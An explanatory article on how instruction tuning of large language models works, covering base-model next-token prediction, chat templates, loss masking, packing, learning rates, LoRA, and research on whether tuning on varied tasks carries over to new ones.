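# Instruction tuning of language models: how it works, why models came to follow varied commands, and how far they have spread

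## What does a language model do before instruction tuning, and what does the tuning change?

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, after which it tends to answer a request instead of continuing it. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, called this method "instruction tuning" and showed that it helps even on kinds of task absent from the training pairs.

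### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who use these systems. The model reads a text and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", it might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller probabilities to thousands of others. To produce text, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model outputs a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

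The probabilities come out of a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 175 billion of them. Pretraining sets their values. A program feeds the model real text and, at each position, compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. The error at that position is

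−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the text goes on with "participants" and the model gave that word 8%, the error is about 2.5. At 16% it would be about 1.8. The program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then does the same for the next batch of text, and so on through the collection. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own right answers. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens, by the count in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), and more recent models train on trillions.

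Learning to predict text teaches a model a good deal. For example, Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that because some web pages quote French phrases with English translations, a model that can translate predicts those pages better than one that cannot. Presumably, models learn facts about Apollo 11 and the usual layout of a recipe for the same reason.

Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model. It adjusts the model's parameters using a smaller, chosen set of texts. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning.

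### The same request before and after tuning

Suppose someone types "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", in the example of Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A tuned model gives the recipe. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) prints a reply to this very request from Google's Gemma, with steps for the ladyfingers and a dusting of cocoa at the end. (It ran to 344 words, although the prompt demanded at least 600.)

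OpenAI published a real example of what the cake line illustrates when it announced InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The prompt was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The GPT-3 output that OpenAI printed was four more requests of the same form, for the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's output began, "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

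GPT-3's output is useless as a reply but reasonable as a prediction of text. On the internet, a line such as "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old" could appear in a list of exercises or essay topics, where it would usually be followed by the next item. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told the news site Axios that the model guesses at a pattern as if the prompt "was text on a random webpage" (Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022)). Nothing in the prompt indicates that the next words should come from somebody who is answering. A base model that always answered would do worse at its training objective, since many requests in its training text go unanswered.

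Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the probabilities GPT-3 computes cover all the ways anyone might continue a prompt, not just how one particular person would. When the prompt was "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, they found that the most common failure was a second French sentence. This is a plausible continuation, because a passage for translation can be longer than one sentence. At other times GPT-3 produced blanks or underscores, as on a worksheet where a student has to fill in the answer.

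A tuned model still computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software still picks one and repeats. Tuning changes the model's parameters, and through them the probabilities, so that after a request, the tokens that begin an answer are more likely than those that begin another request. The moon-landing pair is not a clean measure of how much difference tuning makes, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human feedback as well as on example responses. For a cleaner measure, Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, on only 1,030 instruction–response pairs, then had another language model judge its outputs against those of the untuned original. The untuned model won 2.4% of the comparisons, where two equally good models would each win half. When they tested OLMo-7B, the untuned version won 4.7%.

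Hewitt and colleagues remark that developers now commonly mix instruction data into pretraining, so even a "base model" may have been trained on some. They chose OLMo partly because its developers had not deliberately done this. A recent base model may therefore answer the tiramisu request more often than GPT-3 would have. But when Barolo ran the base and tuned versions of Ministral-3-3B, a small model from Mistral, the base version still treated the instruction as text to complete.

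### Getting answers out of a base model with examples

Because GPT-3 continues patterns, people could still use it for tasks by writing a pattern whose natural continuation was the answer. Brown and colleagues did this by putting solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives. To have GPT-3 correct English, the user writes "Poor English input: I eated the purple berries" followed by "Good English output: I ate the purple berries", and adds a few more such pairs. The user adds a new faulty sentence and ends the prompt with the label "Good English output:". Almost the only plausible continuation is then a corrected sentence.

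This is a few-shot prompt. A one-shot prompt contains one example, and a zero-shot prompt only describes the task. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. The examples raised scores substantially. On French-to-English translation, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 22.4 with no examples and 38.3 with 64 on BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with human translations.

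But the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. Reynolds and McDonell tried the same translation task with no examples, only the labels "French:" and "English:" around the sentence. On what they took to be the 13-billion-parameter model, this scored 33.3, against 27.9 for ten examples in the original format. Adding one example to the bare labels lowered the score to 27.6, because GPT-3 carried over content from the example as though both sentences belonged to one story. Users had to find out what worked by trial and error for each kind of task.

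Even the order of the examples in a prompt could greatly change the result. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had a smaller version of GPT-3 label film reviews as positive or negative from a prompt with four solved examples. Rearranging the same four examples raised its accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. The model favored labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. After three positive examples and a final negative one, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the review with "N/A", measuring how much the model still favored one label, and rescaling the probabilities to cancel that bias. A programmer with access to the probabilities can do this, but it is too much to ask of someone who wants help with a letter.

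A more basic problem is that a few-shot prompt requires solved examples, and someone who wants one letter to a landlord does not have ten good ones. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, suppose that users would rather describe a task than supply examples of it, and add that most users do not know enough about language models to tune a prompt. Early use of OpenAI's API, the paid service through which customers sent text to GPT-3, is consistent with this. Customers did not often send plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so OpenAI had to hire people to write them for training, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Customers had presumably learned that such prompts did not work.

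Instruction tuning removed the need to phrase a request as an unfinished document, but it did not make prompting effortless. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) describes writing good prompts as skilled work that can trouble experienced users, and notes that a slight rephrasing may change the output.

### What counts as instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model further on instruction–response pairs to make it answer requests in general. It is easy to confuse with several related methods.

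Fine-tuning for a single task uses the same kind of training on different data. Before GPT-3, it was the standard way to use a pretrained model. A team collected thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of one task, such as sorting reviews by sentiment, and trained the model on them. The resulting model could sort new reviews, but a different task required a new dataset. Wei and colleagues instead mixed 62 datasets covering many tasks and phrased the examples as instructions, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", so that the model could identify the task from the wording of the request.

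Prompting, with or without examples, does not change a model's parameters. It has an effect only while the prompt is in the model's context, and each user has to repeat the work, whereas a developer does instruction tuning once for all users.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model's parameters using people's preferences rather than a text to reproduce. People compare several outputs for the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the separate model scores highly. InstructGPT was trained first on example responses written by people, and then with RLHF.

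"Instruction tuning" often means only the supervised stage, in which the model trains on given responses, and that is the sense used here. People also use the term loosely for everything that happens after pretraining, which is better called post-training. OpenAI has used the name InstructGPT for models of both kinds, first for those trained only on written examples, which it deployed in January 2021, and then for the 2022 models, which were also trained with RLHF. So when someone credits "instruction tuning" with some virtue of a finished product, they could mean either the supervised stage or all of post-training.

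"Alignment" is a similarly vague term. In Fortune, Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) described the problem as the difficulty of making an AI system do what humans want. In instruction tuning, a model is aligned with its users if it does what they ask. OpenAI complained that GPT-3 was not aligned in this narrower sense, because it was trained to predict internet text rather than to perform the user's task. Ouyang and colleagues also counted unstated wishes, such as the wish for a truthful answer. Their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the hired labelers and OpenAI's own researchers, and they did not equate these preferences with "human values". Doing what users ask can also cause harm, and OpenAI warned that models trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse.

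### Dates

- 2018: McCann and colleagues explore a single model for a range of language tasks in DecaNLP.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
- January 2021: OpenAI deploys an early InstructGPT, trained on written examples only.
- September 2021: Google researchers publish FLAN, the model of Wei and colleagues.
- 27 January 2022: OpenAI announces that InstructGPT is now the default on its API.
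- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which it made by supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF.
- 2023: Open tuned models arrive, among them Stanford's Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama tuned on 52,000 pairs.
- 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, which adds reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
- 2026: Instruction tuning survives as an early step in the training of assistants, with RLHF, training in step-by-step reasoning and training in the use of tools on top of it.

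## How is a model trained on instruction–response pairs?

Instruction tuning trains the model the same way as pretraining, but on text made up of requests followed by good responses. Usually only the response tokens count toward the error.

### Writing the pair as one text

A model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so software first combines each instruction and its response, such as "Name the capital of France" and "Paris," into one text. It does this using a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant.

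*The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training its small model SmolLM3, shows a typical template. Each message opens with a start marker and the name of the role, and closes with an end marker. The French pair becomes a user's turn with the instruction, then an assistant's turn with "Paris." A tokenizer splits the formatted text into tokens, and each marker is a single token that stands for nothing else. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes giving the tags around tool calls their own tokens too. Preliminary tests suggested that this worked better than writing the tags as ordinary text.

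When someone later uses the model, software puts the request in the same template and ends the text just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, and its training has made an answer the likely continuation.

A tuned model often breaks when the template in use differs from the one in training. The model receives markers that were rare or absent in its training, or receives them in unfamiliar places, and what it learned to do after the right marker may not carry over. The course page *SFT & Instruction Tuning* warns developers always to match the two templates. Hugging Face's training software reduces the risk by fetching the template stored with a model and applying it automatically.

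Training examples can also follow the right template but have the wrong contents. An early version of SmolLM3 ignored system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, such as a request to talk like a pirate. Hugging Face traced this to a bug that had replaced the custom system prompt in every training example with a default. Many of those examples had responses written in character, for instance as a vampire, so the model had learned to take on characters without being told to, and it sometimes switched character mid-conversation. The team found the problem only by chatting with the model. The benchmark scores had looked fine, and fixing the bug did not change them.

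### Scoring the response

As in pretraining, the program runs the model over the given text and checks its predictions, so the model does not write a response of its own here. The loss for the pair, as defined by Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n

Here x is the instruction, including the template's markers, and n is the number of tokens in the response. yₜ is the response token at position t, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the response tokens before it. p is the probability the model assigns to yₜ given everything to the right of the bar. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or more.

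Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce this exact response. The following example uses invented numbers and a response of three tokens.

| Response token | Probability before tuning | Loss | Probability after tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
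| end marker | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| whole response | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.84 | 0.18 |

Before tuning, the end marker contributes half of the loss. The model gives "Paris" some probability, but because it has not learned to output the end marker, nine times out of ten it would keep writing after the full stop, perhaps with "Name the capital of Germany".

Developers can lose the end marker in several ways. They may leave it out of the text that counts toward the loss, or the template may use one end marker while the software expects another. *sft trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's training library, tells developers to name the end token explicitly if the template's differs from the default. Developers may also cut long examples to a maximum length, which removes the end of the response, so the model learns nothing about stopping there. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026)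 avoids this by dropping every example over 16,384 tokens, so the remaining ones all keep their endings.

Once the program has the loss, it works out how a small change in each parameter would affect it. This list of effects is the gradient. In its simplest form, the update that follows is

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The optimizers that developers actually use, such as AdamW and Muon, also rescale the step using past gradients. A single update changes the probabilities only slightly, so the "after" columns in the table stand for the effect of many updates on many pairs.

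The loss measures how well the model predicts one particular response, not whether an answer is correct. Suppose the training response to "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris". "The capital of France is Paris." is also a good answer, but raising the probability of "Paris" as the first token leaves less for "The". This matters less with enough varied pairs, but the model still learns the style and length of the responses along with their content.

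### Which tokens count

In the formula, the instruction appears only to the right of the bar. Every probability depends on it, but the loss doesn't include predictions of the instruction's own tokens. Developers exclude these predictions by loss masking, in which they mark each token 1 or 0 and only the tokens marked 1 add to the loss. *Motif 3* (2026) states the usual rule that a prediction counts only if its target token belongs to an assistant response.

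Users' questions are masked because an assistant doesn't need to write them. Hugging Face found that masking improved SmolLM3's scores by only a few points. The effect was largest on IFEval, perhaps because the model became less inclined to repeat the prompt. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions in ways that a program can check.

Training on the instruction as well as the response sometimes works better. Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B this way on seven small datasets, leaving out only the template's markers. With all seven, the average score on 18 standard language tasks rose, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Results varied more on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% with one dataset but stayed at about 33% with LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen pairs. They found that the method helps most when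 instructions are long and responses short, or when there are few examples. They think it reduces overfitting, in which a model learns the particular training examples at the expense of new ones. Consistent with this, models trained on both LIMA's instructions and responses had a higher loss on LIMA's own responses than models trained on the responses alone (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on responses from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32).

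In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) gave the instruction and the response separate weights between 0 and 1 in the training loss. They trained 525 models, testing 35 pairs of weights on each of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The usual choice, 0 for the instruction and 1 for the response, never had the best average score. The best weights beat it by 6.55% on average.

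That figure probably overstates what a developer would gain. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of the 35 settings after seeing the benchmark scores, and a setting picked that way will usually look better than one fixed in advance, even if the differences are partly noise. The gain was also below 5% in nine of the 15 combinations, and the best weight for the instruction varied with the benchmark, from 0.17 on average for a set of reasoning puzzles to 0.48 for IFEval. A developer whose dataset has short responses or very few examples has good reason to try a nonzero weight, but the case against plain masking is weak for a large and varied dataset.

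When conversations have several turns, developers must also choose which assistant turns count toward the loss. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains that has two versions. Every assistant turn counts in the version that responds directly, while only the last assistant turn and its reasoning count in the version that reasons before answering. To make use of the earlier turns as well, JetBrains turned each conversation into up to five examples, each ending at a different assistant turn. Multi-turn examples seem to be necessary. SmolLM3 has an extended reasoning mode that users can switch on, and Hugging Face found that early versions failed badly at switching it on after the first turn. Adding multi-turn examples fixed this.

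When a model uses tools, the text also contains material that neither the user nor the model wrote. If the model calls a search engine, for example, it writes the call, but the results come from outside. *Olmo 3* puts calls in the assistant's role and results in a separate "environment" role, so under a rule like Motif 3's, only the calls count toward the loss. Without such a mask, training would teach the model to make up search results.

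### Long responses and packing

Each update uses a batch of many pairs. The program usually averages the loss over all the response tokens in the batch. Every token then has equal weight, so a 1,000-token response has 100 times the influence of a 10-token response.

Averaging the loss over all tokens gives long responses more weight, which matters when a dataset mixes chat with long reasoning. In an early SmolLM3 mixture, one set of reasoning data made up about 1% of the examples but 11% of the tokens. Hugging Face therefore advises developers to balance their data by tokens. A developer could instead average within each response first, which gives every response equal weight, but then each token in a long proof counts for very little.

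Differences in length also waste computing power. The examples in a batch normally have to be equally long, so the software fills out the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. Packing avoids most of this padding by joining several examples into one long sequence. For SmolLM3, it made training three to five times faster.

Packing can hurt performance on small datasets. A packed batch can hold up to 33 times as many real tokens as an unpacked one, so the model gets fewer updates from the same data. With 128 sequences per batch, packing noticeably lowered SmolLM3's IFEval score. This drop is partly an effect of batch size, since 128 packed sequences contain far more than 128 examples. Hugging Face recommends packing for large datasets but suggests turning it off for small, carefully chosen ones.

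Packed examples can also interfere with each other. By default, a model predicting the answer to the second request in a sequence can draw on the first, even though the two are unrelated. A second kind of mask prevents this by stopping the model from using text from other examples. The Allen Institute used such a mask when training Olmo 3 on long documents, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instella*, did the same for a small model from the chipmaker AMD.

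Mistakes in preparing the data can waste a lot of training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes how the model's developers discarded a whole stage of supervised fine-tuning because of a data-splitting error, then rebuilt the training sequence.

### Learning rate, epochs and overfitting

If the learning rate is too low, the model hardly changes, but if it is too high, the updates can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. Hugging Face says the best rate for supervised fine-tuning is a tenth of the pretraining rate or less. Liu and colleagues used a peak of 4 × 10⁻⁴ in the main stage of Instella's pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in its instruction tuning, which is 40 times lower.

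Within that range, the right value varies a lot. The first *OLMo* (2024) used 2 × 10⁻⁶. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes trying five rates and settling on 4 × 10⁻⁶. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct used 8 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times the rate of the first OLMo. Larger batches usually allow larger steps, which may explain part of the increase, although Hugging Face found it safer to lower the rate slightly when packing. Developers try several values and compare the results, which is practical because the runs are short. Hugging Face's first tests on SmolLM3 took 30 to 90 minutes each on a single machine with eight GPUs.

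An epoch is one pass through the dataset. More epochs give the model more chances to learn from each pair, but also to memorize it. Small datasets usually get more epochs. Chatterjee and colleagues used five for LIMA's roughly 1,000 pairs, two for a set of 52,000 and one for 150,000. The best number of epochs also depends on the skill being taught. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 for five epochs instead of one, the model's average score rose by a few points, while its score on one programming test nearly doubled.

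Developers can detect overfitting by keeping some pairs out of training and measuring the loss on them. If that loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is memorizing the training pairs. The held-out loss is an imperfect guide, because it measures agreement with only one wording of each answer. The Olmo 3 team chose between versions by benchmark scores and then by reading each version's answers to a set of questions.

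### Full training and LoRA

Full training adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store a gradient for each one and, with AdamW, two running averages as well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less memory because it freezes the original parameters and trains only a small addition to them.

Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. If W is such a matrix, LoRA replaces it with

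W + BA

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and only B and A change in training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. After training, the developer can add BA to W once, and the model then runs at its original speed.

The template, the loss and the masking stay the same. However, BA can represent only some of the possible changes to W, and the width of B, called the rank, controls how many. A low rank may be enough to change a model's style and format but too low for a large dataset that covers many skills.

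### Olmo 3 and the recipes of 2026

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3's data and code along with the models, so its training choices are unusually easy to check. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct with the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly.

| Setting | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Mellum 2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Olmo 3 Think, after its supervised stage | Base model |
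| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Epochs | 2 | 3 |
| Packed sequence length | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Batch size | 1 million tokens | 8.4 million tokens |
| Training tokens | 3.4 billion | 47 billion |
| GPUs | 8 to 64 | 128 |

The first row is surprising because Olmo 3 Instruct answers without writing out its reasoning first, yet the Allen Institute started it from a model already trained on 45.4 billion tokens of reasoning examples. An intermediate version scored an average of 47.8 on benchmarks with this step and 44.5 without it. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team trained one version at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and another at 5 × 10⁻⁵, then merged their parameters.

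For instruction tuning, JetBrains used the same optimizer as in Mellum 2's pretraining, Muon, with a peak learning rate a tenth as high. The rate climbed to that peak over the first 100 updates, then fell gradually to a tenth of it. JetBrains dropped examples that did not fit into a packed sequence instead of truncating them, so the remaining examples kept their end markers.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) departs further from the standard recipe by placing a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, to fix weaknesses found in testing. For the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, this round covered 330 billion tokens, more than all of GPT-3's pretraining.

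Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026), in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, changed the loss itself. They wanted to teach tool use to GLM-5.2, an already capable open model with 744 billion parameters, from a small set of examples without harming its other abilities. They multiplied each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token, so surprising tokens counted for less. They also added a penalty for drifting from the original model, and used a very low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for a single epoch. In the Paris example, this weighting would shrink the end marker's contribution from 2.30 to 0.23, making it the smallest of the three. That is reasonable for a model that already stops in the right place, but presumably a poor way to teach a base model to stop. Du and colleagues report large gains over their company Writer's previous model, but Palmyra x6 also had a new base model, so it is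 unclear how much the changed loss contributed.

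## Does training on some tasks carry over to tasks never trained on?

Training on a broad mixture of tasks usually raises scores on types of task not in the mixture, and a more varied mixture tends to raise them further. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from using the instructions and how much from learning what an answer should look like.

### FLAN

The training loss doesn't guarantee better answers to kinds of requests outside the dataset. Wei and colleagues ran the first large test of whether instruction tuning improves those answers in 2021. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. For each of their 62 datasets, they wrote ten instruction templates, up to three of which reversed the task. For example, some templates for a dataset of movie reviews labeled by sentiment asked the model to write a review.

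The FLAN researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To test a cluster, they tuned a fresh copy of LaMDA-PT on the others, so "FLAN" refers to several models. This is stricter than holding out a single dataset, because a model trained on one translation dataset has already practiced for the next. They also left out clusters too similar to the one being tested, such as paraphrase detection when they tested inference.

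FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. On ten datasets, FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 with them. These counts use whichever prompt template did best on separate development data. Scores averaged over all templates are a better guide to what an ordinary user would get.

GPT-3 is also a different model with different pretraining, so comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT better isolates the effect of tuning. Bosma and Wei (2021) report in *Introducing FLAN* that tuning improved on zero-shot prompting in all but four of the 25 tasks. Tuning was less effective for sentence completion. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tasks that tested common sense or the reference of pronouns, mostly by asking the model to finish a text. Wei and colleagues argue that pretraining already teaches a model to finish sentences, so an instruction to do so is redundant.

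This took very little training. Wei and colleagues tuned LaMDA-PT for 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each. That is about 246 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in the model's pretraining data.

To find out what the gains depended on, they varied the number of clusters, the instructions and the size of the model. In the first test, they held out three clusters (inference, commonsense reasoning and factual questions) and trained on one to seven others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. They added the clusters with the most datasets first, so the test cannot show which clusters helped most.

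Two versions of the model trained without instructions did much worse than FLAN on held-out clusters. One was trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. The other was trained with a label naming the task and dataset in place of each instruction. The bare version had an obvious disadvantage, since it was given instructions for the first time in the test, but the labeled version did worse even when the test used labels.

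On held-out tasks, tuning helped the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but, surprisingly, hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity, leaving none for following instructions in general.

### Why smaller models gained in T0

A month later, Sanh, Webson and a large group of colleagues (2021) published the opposite result for smaller models in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They tuned models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters in much the same way, and both improved on held-out tasks. The larger one, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets despite being about 16 times smaller.

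Sanh and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement, one of which is pretraining. FLAN's base model was a decoder, which reads text from left to right and predicts the next token. T0 was built from Google's T5, which has a separate encoder that can use the whole request at once and had learned mainly by filling in gaps in text. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* by pretraining several kinds of model on the same 168 billion tokens and tuning them on T0's data. Before tuning, the next-token decoder did best among the models trained to continue text, scoring 44.2% on one set of tasks against 39.9% for the encoder-decoder. After tuning, the encoder-decoder trained on gap-filling came first.

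That model had 11 billion parameters and the decoders 4.8 billion, so size could explain part of its lead. But training a decoder on gap-filling before tuning also made it clearly better, even compared with a decoder trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary pretraining instead. The pretraining explanation therefore looks at least partly right.

The other explanation is the variety of the prompts. Sanh and colleagues collected theirs from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to be creative. In one prompt, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether to merge two questions. Training with one prompt per dataset improved on the base model, and raising the average to 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets. Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from extra prompt templates, perhaps because theirs were more alike.

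Differences in the amount of tuning and in the baselines could also matter. Wang, Roberts and colleagues followed T0's procedure for 13 billion tokens, about 53 times as much tuning as FLAN received, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of the extra tuning. Sanh and colleagues gave the untuned model the same instructions as T0, whereas Wei and colleagues gave their untuned model, LaMDA-PT, the prompts written for GPT-3 because it performed badly with instructions. If they did the same in their test of model size, their small tuned models were compared with a stronger baseline.

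Eight billion parameters is not a general threshold, even for decoders. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned the original 7-billion-parameter Llama on several hundred tasks. On held-out tasks that call for free-text answers, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100, rose from 14.3 to 48.8.

### More tasks, larger models and worked reasoning

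Those several hundred tasks came from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), the largest collection of its time. It expanded the original Natural Instructions from 61 tasks to 1,616, with the help of 88 contributors. Each task has a few worked examples and a written definition, which averages 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's instructions. Wang, Mishra and colleagues tuned T5 on 757 of the tasks to produce Tk-Instruct, then tested it on 119 English tasks from held-out categories. Every model in the table received the definition and two examples.

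| Model or method | ROUGE-L on 119 held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer from an example in the prompt | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, untuned | 30.2 |
| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5, trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct closed most of the gap between the untuned T5 and a T5 trained on the test tasks themselves. Its lead over InstructGPT is less impressive than it looks, because the test tasks are research benchmarks in a format Tk-Instruct was trained on, while OpenAI trained InstructGPT for its customers' requests, which are quite different.

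Scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, and model size had a similar effect. The two were partly interchangeable. A 770-million-parameter model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, and a 3-billion-parameter one trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4. But adding more examples of each task stopped helping at about 64.

Google then assembled 1,836 tasks, including most of the earlier collections, and used them to tune PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, into Flan-PaLM. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) examined the parts of this recipe using T5 models, mostly the 3-billion-parameter one. They measured carry-over on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters.

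MMLU scores kept rising up to 1,836 training tasks for every model except the smallest, which peaked earlier. That fits Wei and colleagues' idea about limited capacity, although for T5 the limit seems to be much lower than 8 billion parameters. Scores on tasks in the training mixture peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. Adding more tasks can therefore hurt results for a developer who only cares about a few known ones.

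Some of the new data showed the reasoning before the answer, a format known as chain of thought. When Longpre and colleagues removed these examples, the score on BIG-Bench Hard with reasoning prompts fell from 33.9 to 18.2, while the MMLU score fell only from 50.3 to 47.5. Removing the reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, lowered the MMLU score much more, to 41.7. Reversing tasks adds variety without requiring new data.

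Counting tasks can be misleading, however. The same T5 model scored 41.4 on MMLU after tuning on the original FLAN data and only 35.6 after tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 25 times as many tasks. The two collections define a "task" differently, and FLAN's prompts often list the possible answers, which may be better practice for multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU.

### Do the models use the instructions?

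If models improve on new tasks because they have learned to follow instructions, then training them with damaged instructions should spoil the improvement. Kung and Peng tested this with a 770-million-parameter T5 and the Super-NaturalInstructions data. In one experiment, they reduced the task definitions to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks and removed them entirely for other tasks. In another, they kept the definitions but replaced the worked example with one that had the right format but a wrong answer.

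Models with stripped definitions scored almost as well as normal ones, as did models trained on misleading examples, provided each task had no more than 50 training items. With 200 items per task, models trained on correct examples scored slightly better.

Kung and Peng then found that a model that knew the permitted labels and guessed among them would score 42.6% on classification. The untuned T5 scored about 13%, largely because only 27% of its outputs were permitted labels. Training on one item per task raised that share to 97% and the score to 43%, which is no better than guessing. With 200 items per task the score reached 52%, so the model eventually learned something more, but most of the improvement came from learning to answer in the right format.

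Format also explains much of T0's poor showing in the table above. T0 could do many of these tasks but did not answer in the expected form. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose a permitted label, its classification accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, higher than that of their own Tk-Instruct model under the same constraint.

I is tempting to conclude that tuned models do not understand instructions, but the experiment with stripped definitions does not show this.

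The prompts still contained two worked examples, from which a person could often infer the task too. Wang, Mishra and colleagues had measured the two sources of information separately in a 3-billion-parameter model. Without examples, the model scored 45.0 when given a task definition and 21.2 when given only a task label. It scored 49.3 with two examples alone and 54.3 with both the examples and the definition. The definition clearly helps, but examples can provide much of the same benefit. Misleading examples in the test prompts lowered every model's score, which shows that the models also used the examples.

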